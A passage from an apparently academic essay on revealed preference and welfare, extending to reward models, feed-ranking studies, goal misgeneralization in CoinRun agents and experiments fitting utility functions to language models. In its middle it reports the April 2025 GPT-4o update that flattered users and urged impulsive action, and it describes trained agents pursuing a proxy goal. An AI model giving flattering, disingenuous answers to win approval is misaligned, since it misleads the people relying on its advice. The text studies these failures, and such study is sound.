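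Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that an economist's ordering describes anything in the mind. In an example that Beck reports, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and the next day she drinks tea to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices, an economist has to rank options as specific as "tea before an important meeting", but the woman need not have thought about meetings on the first morning.

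This is a good objection to the idea that people consciously form the whole ordering before they choose. But Hausman treats a complete ranking as an idealisation, which works well enough when the omitted details do not affect the choice. He adds that people's behaviour is no more fine-grained than their desires. A record of whether the woman drank coffee or tea on many mornings would not help an economist predict that she will choose tea when she has a sore throat.

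Defining preferences by choices also brings back Sen's worry about circular explanation. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by *unification*, bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without naming causes. C unifies Ana's choices from four menus by deriving them all from one ranking. But it does the same for Bea, so it cannot explain why only Ana would welcome the cancellation.

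*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choice, because it has content that no general choice procedure can capture. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer's rule is stricter than the practice they want to protect.

Their definition of welfare also does not determine what the hospital should do. An economist who recommends compensating Ana for the cancelled shift must add the premise that people ought to get what they would choose. This principle is respectable, but it is a value judgement, and Ana's case is a reason to doubt that following it always serves people's well-being.

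### Becker's wider utility function

Becker wanted to explain more of human behaviour than Gul and Pesendorfer's description of choice could. He put whatever people care about into the utility function and kept the rest of the economist's method, in which people do the best they can with limited money and time. In his 1992 Nobel lecture, he said that people maximise their welfare as they conceive it, whether they are selfish, altruistic or spiteful.

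Becker's treatment of altruism fits Ines, who pays her sister's rent. Suppose she earns £2,700 a month and her sister earns £900. Let c be what Ines spends on herself and s what her sister spends, and suppose that Ines maximises

2 log c + log s.

Ines and her sister have £3,600 between them. This function is highest when Ines spends twice as much as her sister, so Ines gives her sister £300, which leaves Ines with £2,400 and her sister with £1,200.

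If the government takes £100 a month from Ines and pays it to her sister, Ines will reduce her gift to £200, and each will spend what she spent before. The model therefore predicts that small transfers between people like Ines and her sister have no effect. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested a prediction of this kind on American families in 1997. They estimated that moving a dollar of income from a child to parents who were supporting that child raised the parents' gifts by less than 13 cents, while the altruism model implied a full dollar. The model failed badly in this case, but the test shows that it is not empty, because evidence can contradict it.

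Becker dealt with habit by letting past consumption affect present utility. In his 1988 model of addiction with Kevin Murphy, each cigarette makes later ones more attractive, and smokers take this into account. If they hear that a tax will rise next year, they should start cutting down now, whereas a smoker who never thinks ahead would wait until the price changed.

Becker's method drops self-centred welfare, since Ines's utility depends on her sister's spending, but it keeps self-goal choice. If we take "welfare as they conceive it" literally, the method also keeps self-welfare goal. In that case, a wider utility function alone cannot represent Tom, who wants the bog to survive even though its survival does not benefit him.

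We can write such a function for Ana. The numbers below apply when the shift is available, so staying at home or visiting her uncle means breaking her promise.

| Option | Ana's rest | Uncle's company | Broken promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay at home | 4 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| visit uncle | 2 | 3 | −6 | −1 |
| work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana works if she can. If the hospital cancels the shift, the penalty disappears and she visits her uncle, because the visit totals 5 and staying at home totals 4. These numbers fit her choices from all four menus, and by these numbers the cancellation is a gain, from 0 to 5. A function that gave Bea 5 for working, 3 for the visit and 1 for staying at home would fit the same choices, but the cancellation would be a loss, from 5 to 3.

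A defender of Becker can point out that one more choice would help tell the two nurses apart. If the colleague releases each of them from her promise but leaves the shift open, we would expect Ana to visit her uncle and Bea to go to work. Working after a release is not quite the same option as working under a promise, but the hospital would still learn more from the offer than from another year of ordinary rotas.

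The offer would not show what the −6 stands for. It might be the guilt Ana would feel, in which case it is part of her welfare and working was best for her. Or she might feel no guilt and simply think people should keep their promises, in which case she would have been better off in bed. The totals are the same either way, so an economist who looks only at them can't tell whether keeping the promise was good for Ana.

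An economist who keeps the columns separate can recover all three relations from one function. If Ana would feel no guilt, the rest column ranks the options as W does. Adding her uncle's company gives G, and adding the broken promise gives C. But this works only because the economist knew which motives to list separately.

### Whether one ranking explains too little

Sen objected that a ranking that reflects all of a person's motives explains too little. If we know only that Ana prefers the shift to the visit, we cannot say what she would do if the hospital moved visiting hours to the evening or her colleague released her from the promise.

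Hausman agrees that a bare ranking is uninformative. If economists had nothing to say about where preferences come from, he writes, they could explain a choice only by saying that the agent preferred it. But they can predict, for example, how settling a lawsuit against a company will affect demand for its shares. Even tastes can respond to reasons. Margaret may think that only flavour matters when she chooses strawberry ice cream over coffee, but she may change her mind if she learns that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli.

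In the same way, an economist can study the causes of Ana's ranking. If she wants her uncle to have company, she will probably be interested in evening visits, which she could combine with the shift. If she ranks the shift first only because of the promise, she will probably accept being released from it. Hausman's reply therefore answers the claim that anyone who uses a single ranking must explain too little.

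However, the predictions about Ana come from the causes of her ranking, which include the distinctions Sen wanted economists to draw. Sen could accept Hausman's whole procedure and say that he had been describing some of those causes. The total ranking is still useful, because we can't predict from a list of Ana's motives what she will do when they conflict. We also have to know that, on the day, the promise outweighs her uncle's company. On this view, Pettit's question of whether the promise displaced her goals or modified them is about how it came to affect her choice.

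### Words, predictions and policies

We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by describing Ana without the word "preference". Sen and Hausman could agree that she would have visited her uncle if she had made no promise, that she would have been best off in bed, and that she went to work because she had promised to. Sen would add that she acted against a preference, and Hausman that the promise gave her a new one. If they disagree about nothing else, their choice of description makes no difference to what she will do next or how her day went.

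Some disagreements remain after we remove the word "preference". Becker's function gives Ana's promise a weight, so a large enough benefit should lead her to break it. If her uncle became seriously ill and his company counted for 10 instead of 3, the visit would score 6 and she would visit him instead of going to the ward. Many people would do the same. But if she would not break one promise even to keep two others, she is probably following a rule, like Omar in the queue, and not weighing promises. Hausman's definition can count either pattern as a preference, so it does not predict which one we will find.

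Definitions can also affect policy. Suppose a company wants to drain the bog that Tom cares about, which would be worth £1.5 million to local farmers. Another 100,000 people who will never see the bog would pay £20 each to save it. Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay, so it values saving the bog at £2 million and recommends keeping it.

If all these people are like Tom, Hausman and McPherson's view implies that the £2 million is not evidence of any loss of welfare, because the bog's survival does not make them better off. A comparison of people's welfare alone would then favour the farmers. The government might still have good reasons to save the bog, and could give weight to what Tom thinks as a citizen. But it should not record £20 as a benefit to him, although an economist who defines a benefit as whatever people would choose will do so.

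If the 100,000 people are more like Ines and would be miserable to learn that the bog had gone, the £20 does reflect a loss to each of them. Both kinds of people would give the same figure in a survey, so officials who want to measure welfare have to ask people why they would pay.

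## Machines that learn what people want from what they choose

Officials can ask people why they would pay to save a bog, but the companies that train chatbots and rank social media feeds work mostly from records of what people picked or clicked. They have to turn these records into something a computer can maximise, usually by giving each option one number, which puts all the options in a single ordering.

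### Learning from pairs of answers

Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People called raters read two answers to the same question and pick one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that fits the raters' picks. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The *Bradley-Terry model* links the scores to the picks. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

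P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With scores of 2 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82 percent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If 82 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting scores are about 1.5 apart.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers often assume people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they pick each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, they pick at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

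This model assumes that people make mistakes at random, and less often as the gap between the options widens, so it cannot treat a choice that most people make as a mistake. In the cold-water study, 22 of 32 students chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. A reward model fitted to their choices would score the longer trial 0.79 higher, and a system trained on those scores would give people the extra pain.

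The formula also leaves out what the raters thought they were reporting. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether to volunteer for a fifth week of night shifts. Answer A praises her dedication, and answer B asks how she has been sleeping. When developers ask which answer would be nicer to receive, 80 percent of raters pick A. When they ask which would do Ana more good, 80 percent pick B. The formula puts A ahead by 1.39 points in the first case and B ahead by the same margin in the second. If the developers just ask which answer is "better", and half the raters take that to mean nicer while the other half take it to mean more good for Ana, the picks split evenly and both answers get the same score, even though neither group thought they were equally good.

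Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement that takes everything into account. Raters often report something narrower than any of these, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. The reward model fits one score per answer, whichever of these the raters report.

### One pattern of behaviour, three explanations

A related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, is meant to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants when we do not know how well they plan.

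The model of a person has three parts. The *reward function* R measures how much the person wants each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors. The *policy* π is the resulting behaviour, so p(R) = π, and it is the only part an observer sees.

Suppose Dev always takes cake from the canteen when he is tired and fruit when he is rested. Each row below explains everything he does:

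| What Dev wants | How he plans | What a system serving this reward would give him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every action scores 0 | He does the same things whatever he wants | Anything |
| Cake when tired and fruit when rested score 1, and anything else scores 0 | He picks the action with the highest score | Cake when tired, fruit when rested |
| Cake when tired and fruit when rested score −1, and anything else scores 0 | He picks the action with the lowest score | Fruit when tired, cake when rested |

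Most of us would prefer a fourth explanation, that Dev always wants fruit but gives in to cake when he is tired. Watching him for longer would not help us choose between the explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows his whole policy. The policy does not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what Dev does.

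When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces that policy. The explanations in the table contain little else, so they are about as short as possible. The fourth is longer, because it has to describe what Dev wants and how tiredness interferes with his choices. We can also construct its opposite, which is nearly the same length, by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back.

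This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the fourth explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the result should hold in any reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which define what counts as a sensible interpretation of a person and cannot come from observation. An analyst who assumes that Ana pursues her own goals and makes no mistakes is making normative assumptions, and the theorem implies that no amount of further observation could justify them.

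Asking Dev what he wants helps only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. Speaking is also behaviour, so a person who always acted against his own wishes might misreport them too. This assumption is easy to accept, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many assumptions of this kind. In practice, engineers have to choose the assumptions and build them in.

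Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Dev's choice of cake would then be a shortcut that saves effort when he is tired, and the idea that he always picks what he wants least would look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann discussed a related proposal, which treats biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that human goals differ from what evolution selected for. The newer proposal avoids the second objection if it makes no claim about evolution.

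Even a perfect account of how people plan would not let the system separate W from G. It could infer that Tom wants a distant bog to survive, but not whether the bog's survival does him any good. It would also get Omar's habit of queuing wrong, treating it either as one of his goals or as evidence that he is bad at getting seats.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have enormous records of what their users do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether users wanted the posts that this kind of ranking selects.

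In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The participants read the posts in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Those political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked the posts they saw, so an engineer who looked only at time spent would have counted the algorithm as a clear success.

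Milli and colleagues then built a third selection for each user by taking the ten posts the user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had collected. These posts were less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from leaving out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Nobody used this feed, and it was drawn from very few posts, so it gives only a rough idea of what a platform could do.

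The study shows that engagement and stated preference can differ, but it doesn't show which is closer to welfare. A user may say she wants to see a grim report about a war because she wants to be well informed, although it will spoil her evening. The participants' moods are more direct evidence of welfare. The algorithm's posts made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also happier, by 0.12.

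Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feed on X, formerly Twitter, with people's broader values. They surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts. They then calculated how closely each user's ranking of the values matched other rankings, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

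The match between users' values and the posts of the accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The match between users' values and those the algorithm promoted averaged −0.15. So people had chosen accounts that fitted their values fairly well, but the algorithm tended to pick out the posts that fitted least. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, so the finding is much firmer for Democrats.

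Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain the mismatch. Users of both parties liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts in order to argue with them, X's algorithm will show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study did not test it experimentally. The data on users' own engagement are also limited, covering only 961 actions by 149 people, with replies making up under 7 percent of engagement.

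Someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be putting up with a worse mood to pursue a goal she cares about, and may hope never to see such a claim again. An algorithm that treats her reply as evidence that she wants similar posts gets both her goals and her welfare wrong.

### A chatbot that was too agreeable

OpenAI had a similar problem with direct approval. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

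*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's initial explanation, says that the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. As a result, according to a sentence from the post quoted by Willison (2025), the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A thumbs-up is a choice a user makes moments after reading an answer. If she has asked whether to leave her job and the chatbot has told her she is brave, she may press the button before she has thought about how to pay the rent. Her approval is real, but OpenAI can learn little from it about whether the advice was good for her. Correct belief is the premise most likely to fail here, of those needed to infer welfare from choice, because she cannot yet know what the advice will lead to. OpenAI's account is a diagnosis of its own product,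 not a controlled experiment, so we cannot tell from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The remedy in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with a user who grows to need the praise and stays satisfied for years. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Such adaptation would not show up in later ratings.

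### The argument against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that collecting better preferences would not be enough to solve the problem in these cases. They call the dominant approach *preferentist*, because it takes preferences to represent what people value and aims to satisfy them. Their main objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A record that someone prefers one answer to another leaves out the reasons, and without them a system cannot infer how the preference should apply in a new situation.

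Ana's promise is a good example. Reward functions usually give a number to each action in each state of the world, and these numbers are added up over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the state includes all the relevant history. Suppose a scheduling system records only the date and the vacant shifts. Ana works whenever she can, so the system infers that working scores highest for her. When the hospital cancels the promised shift, the system may volunteer her for a shift on another ward. She would have no reason to take it, and taking it would mean missing both the visit and the rest.

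Preferences also change. When a person changes her mind because she has learned something, a system could try to satisfy the preferences she would have if she were better informed. But if she takes up a new way of life, or adapts to an oppressive one, her new preferences are not necessarily better or worse informed than her old ones. The system then has to choose which set to satisfy, and it cannot make that choice from the preferences alone.

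Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scores for some tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to weigh quality against cost, so a single ranking works well enough. For a general assistant that helps someone over many years, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the person's preferences with a standard suited to the assistant's role, which everyone affected should help negotiate. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what the person wants and help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It would sometimes put the person's values ahead of their latest request, and it would refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

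They argue that developers already work this way without saying so. Raters who judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless are applying a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about what the standard requires.

This is a persuasive account of what many raters do, but the proposal would keep much of the old method. The developers would ask raters a better question, then fit one score per answer with the same formula. If raters find flattering answers more helpful, flattering answers will still score higher. The proposal helps only if people can apply the standard more reliably than they can report their preferences, which probably varies by standard. For example, it is easier to check whether an answer is true than whether it respects someone's deeper values.

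Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the criticism also applies to attempted fixes. When someone puts her career before her relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. An economist can try to exclude choices made under pressure or addiction, but the preferences don't determine what counts as either, so the economist has to decide. Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models, which represent values together with the reasons for them, but acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical.

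### The case for staying with choices

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) rejects revealed preference as a measure of benefit but fairly summarizes the arguments for it. Choices contain fine detail about how each person wants to live. They show which priorities survive when people have to give something up, whereas people can say something matters to them without giving up anything. People don't need to be eloquent or introspective to make choices, and others can check the record of what they chose. A system that follows choices also avoids imposing "better values" from above.

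The risk of imposing values on people is serious when a few companies run the systems. An economist could object to Milli and colleagues' third feed because people may tell a survey what they think a good citizen should say. A platform that then overrides what they do in private favors the preferences they present in public. A company that claims to know what is good for its users could also do great harm if it is mistaken, or if its view of their good happens to suit its advertisers.

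Edelman's alternative is to interview people about their choices. Suppose Janet takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children. He would ask what she was looking for when she found it. If she had considered many ways of taking responsibility for her family, the job expresses one of her values. If she was searching for any job at all, it mostly reflects a bad situation. The distinction is useful, but nobody could interview every user about every click, and Edelman concedes that the interviews demand more introspection than choices do and are much harder to verify.

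The defenders of choice are right that choices are easy to collect and hard to replace, but their claim about paternalism is weaker. Before a platform can rank posts by engagement, it has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, and it can't work that out from users' behaviour alone. Chambers and Hayashi's scoring rule also needed weights from outside the choice data. A company that sets the weight of a reply at 27 has made a judgement about what its users want, even if it gave no thought to their good. Asking users what they want to see is arguably less paternalistic, since it lets them correct the company.

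### Which relation a delegate should serve

Ana has promised to cover a shift tomorrow, and she tells an AI assistant to wake her at six. An assistant that served C would let the alarm ring. One that served G would reset it for ten, in time for her uncle's visiting hours. One that served W would turn it off.

People who design or write about such systems disagree about what the systems should aim for. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, preferences, interests and values.

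Platforms that rank by engagement serve something like C in practice. Economists who define welfare by choice, such as Gul and Pesendorfer, could defend the same target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell as targeting a person's preferences about her own good, which is closer to W as she sees it.

Other models start from goals. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) describe a model by Newman and colleagues in which a human sets a goal and a robot helps to achieve it. They object that the goal may be trivial and unrelated to the person's well-being. In their view, which combines G with W, an assistant should help people advance their life plans and well-being while respecting everyone's basic rights. They also count unjustified paternalism as a failure.

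Gabriel favours systems that do what they morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a system should follow what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put such abstract principles into practice, which is one reason they prefer standards for particular roles.

Roles seem to matter more than any one relation. A system that looks after a small child should serve the child's welfare, much as a trustee would. For a competent adult such as Ana, the most defensible rule is probably to follow her deliberate instructions, use her goals where those instructions don't cover the situation, and treat her welfare as a reason to speak up but not to overrule her. The assistant should therefore wake her at six. If it turned the alarm off, it would be deciding for her to break her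 promise. It could reasonably have mentioned the night before that she had slept badly all week.

This rule does not support ranking a feed by engagement, because lingering on a post is not an instruction. But if Ana tells the assistant at three in the morning to cancel everything, the assistant has to decide whether she means it, which requires an assumption about when people's words express their considered wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the assistant cannot derive that assumption from her past behaviour alone.

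Suppose that at five, while Ana is still asleep, the hospital cancels her shift. Her instruction no longer serves its purpose, so the assistant has to rely on what it knows about her goals. It could move the alarm to ten and leave a message that the shift is cancelled and that she is short of sleep. She can then decide whether to get up and visit her uncle.

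## The goals, choices and possible welfare of artificial agents

When Ana's assistant moves the alarm to ten, it serves her goals. We can also treat the assistant as an agent and ask what its own choices (C), goals (G) and welfare (W) would be. C is the easiest to find, because we can check a log of what the assistant chose from each set of options to see whether its choices are consistent. It has a G only if it is trying to bring something about, and a W only if it can be well or badly off.

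Systems that learn by reinforcement also have a *reward*, which is easy to confuse with G or W. During training, software scores the system's actions and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nothing in this procedure requires the system to enjoy its score the way a dog enjoys a biscuit. Developers can usually switch off the scoring after training without changing how the system behaves. Equating reward with W therefore requires a further argument, and experiments with a video game show that reward need not match G either.

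### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it. An agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

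The reward was correctly given for getting the coin. But in the training levels, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, so the agent's record fits both goals, just as one record of choices fits both Ana and Bea. Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart, much as cancelling the shift did for the two nurses.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

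More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

The original agent's goal is harder to identify. Its network had two parts, an *actor* that picked the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To see whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. It acted against its own goals each time if the critic's estimates are its goal relation,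 but not if we infer its goal from its moves.

An agent that goes to the wrong place may have no goal and only be following a habit, like a man who turns towards his office on a Saturday. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed routine. They tried it in a small maze, scoring each explanation by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so that lower is better. One program kept going to the place where the goal used to be. The pursuit explanation scored 14.1 and the routine explanation 30, so the program counts as having a goal, though the wrong one. Another program had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved. Its scores were 72 for pursuit and 69 for routine, slightly favouring the routine.

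This fits the idea that a goal is something an agent would promote by other means if it could. By that standard, the CoinRun agent had a simple goal, since it made its way to the right through levels it had never seen. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) trained agents on the same game and found signs that the agents' internal states did not represent the coin at all, so the CoinRun agent doesn't seem to have considered the coin and rejected it.

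### What follows from choices that nobody can exploit

Some AI researchers expect capable systems to have well-defined goals because of an argument about consistency. It runs as follows:

1. An agent with circular preferences can lose money for nothing, like the stamp collector.
2. Developers and competitors will tend to eliminate such weaknesses, so a capable agent will not have them.
3. An agent that nobody can exploit chooses as if it had a complete and transitive ordering.
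4. A complete and transitive ordering of finitely many options has a utility function.
5. So a capable agent chooses as if it were maximising a utility function.

The third step does not follow, because an agent with gaps in its ranking can also avoid exploitation. Ana had such a gap, since she could not rank a research job against a ward job, even when the ward job paid £500 more. An agent with the same gap might give up the better-paid ward job for the research job, then give up the research job for the ward job at its original pay, losing £500 a year for nothing. But it can prevent this without filling the gap if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up.

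A machine's choices may look complete simply because of how engineers built it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes path-planning software for self-driving cars that combines weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other aims into one number and picks the path with the best result. Any two paths then count as better, worse or equal, and the software cannot represent them as incomparable. Engineers can instead ask for every option that no other option improves on in one respect without being worse in another. But two options on that list may be equally good or incomparable, or one may be plainly preferable, and the list does not distinguish these cases. Wang treats language models separately, since they can at least describe a choice as hard.

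Even if we grant all five steps, the conclusion is only about C. Suppose a machine in Ana's canteen holds a printed list of ten dishes and serves whichever available dish is highest on the list. Its choices satisfy the weak axiom, nobody can pump money out of it, and a utility function represents it perfectly. Yet if the pasta ran out, the machine would do nothing to get more, so we have no reason to think it is trying to get pasta served. The machine is also no better off when someone takes the pasta. To learn about G, we would have to check whether an agent promotes its top-ranked outcomes in other ways. To learn about W, we would also need an account of what can be good for a machine.

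### One ranking for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

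To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

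This formula fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. They conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that some of the values are disturbing. They estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

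This is good evidence that large models have something close to a choice relation. The open questions show that the relation extends beyond pairs of printed options, but naming a painting is still a choice, so we can't infer from the answer whether the model would do anything else to save the painting. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the fitted utilities from activity inside the networks. The networks therefore contain this information, though it might affect only their answers to questions like these.

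### Rewording, reordering and a third answer

If the ranking comes from the model and not from how the questions are presented, it should persist when the presentation changes but the meaning stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, replacing "A" and "B" with other labels, and placing the questions inside long software logs. The resulting rankings remained highly correlated.

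The order of the options caused more trouble. When a model had no firm preference, it often chose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers from the two orders, which turned each of these pairs into a tie. Because the averaging made the utility functions fit better, they concluded that repeating a letter indicates indifference.

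Another reading treats the order of the options as part of the setting, like the tick on Leo's pension form. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P\* then leaves these pairs unranked rather than equal. An experimenter could check which reading is right by making one of the outcomes slightly better. An indifferent model would then choose the better outcome in either order, so a model that still gave the same letter in both orders would not be indifferent.

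Other studies have found models' answers much less stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

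Changes in wording can matter even more. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study that asked models whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, then tried other versions of the question. The effects on the models' answers ranged from 69 to 100 percentage points. Not all of this is inconsistency, because one version replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it is morally permissible, and a person could reasonably think it is permissible to pull the lever but answer no when asked whether they should.

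When Khan and colleagues also let a model answer that it was indifferent between the outcomes, the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues about the value of lives in different countries failed to replicate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

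The forced choices and the neutral answers are consistent. A model that picks Japan over the United States when it must choose, and the neutral answer when that is available, satisfies contraction, and its choices fit the ordering neutral, Japan, United States. But this is an ordering of *answers*. The neutral answer may come first because developers trained the model not to rank human lives. If so, the forced choice shows only which answer the model gives when the neutral one is unavailable, which is weak evidence about how it would act if lives were at stake. An answer of "depends" is also ambiguous. It may reflect a gap in the model's ranking, or the question may have left out something that matters.

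### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

People usually put more effort into a task if success would bring about something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this idea to test whether a model's ranking guides anything besides its answers to questions about the ranking.

The researchers first fitted utility functions to seven models' forced choices between outcomes, using the same statistical method as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of various religions or nationalities and among various animal species. The functions correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back from the fitting, so each model had a clear ranking of the outcomes.

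The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The models produced two versions of each piece of work, one where the outcome was high in their own ranking and one where it was low. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without being told which was which.

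Over 8,400 such comparisons, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, leaving out ties. The margin of error ran from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman checked that the quality of the work could change for other reasons:

| What differed between the two prompts | Which version we count | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
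| high-ranked or low-ranked outcome | high-ranked | 51.2% |
| appeal for special effort, or none | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "world-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| harmful cause, or no cause | harmful | 40.5% |

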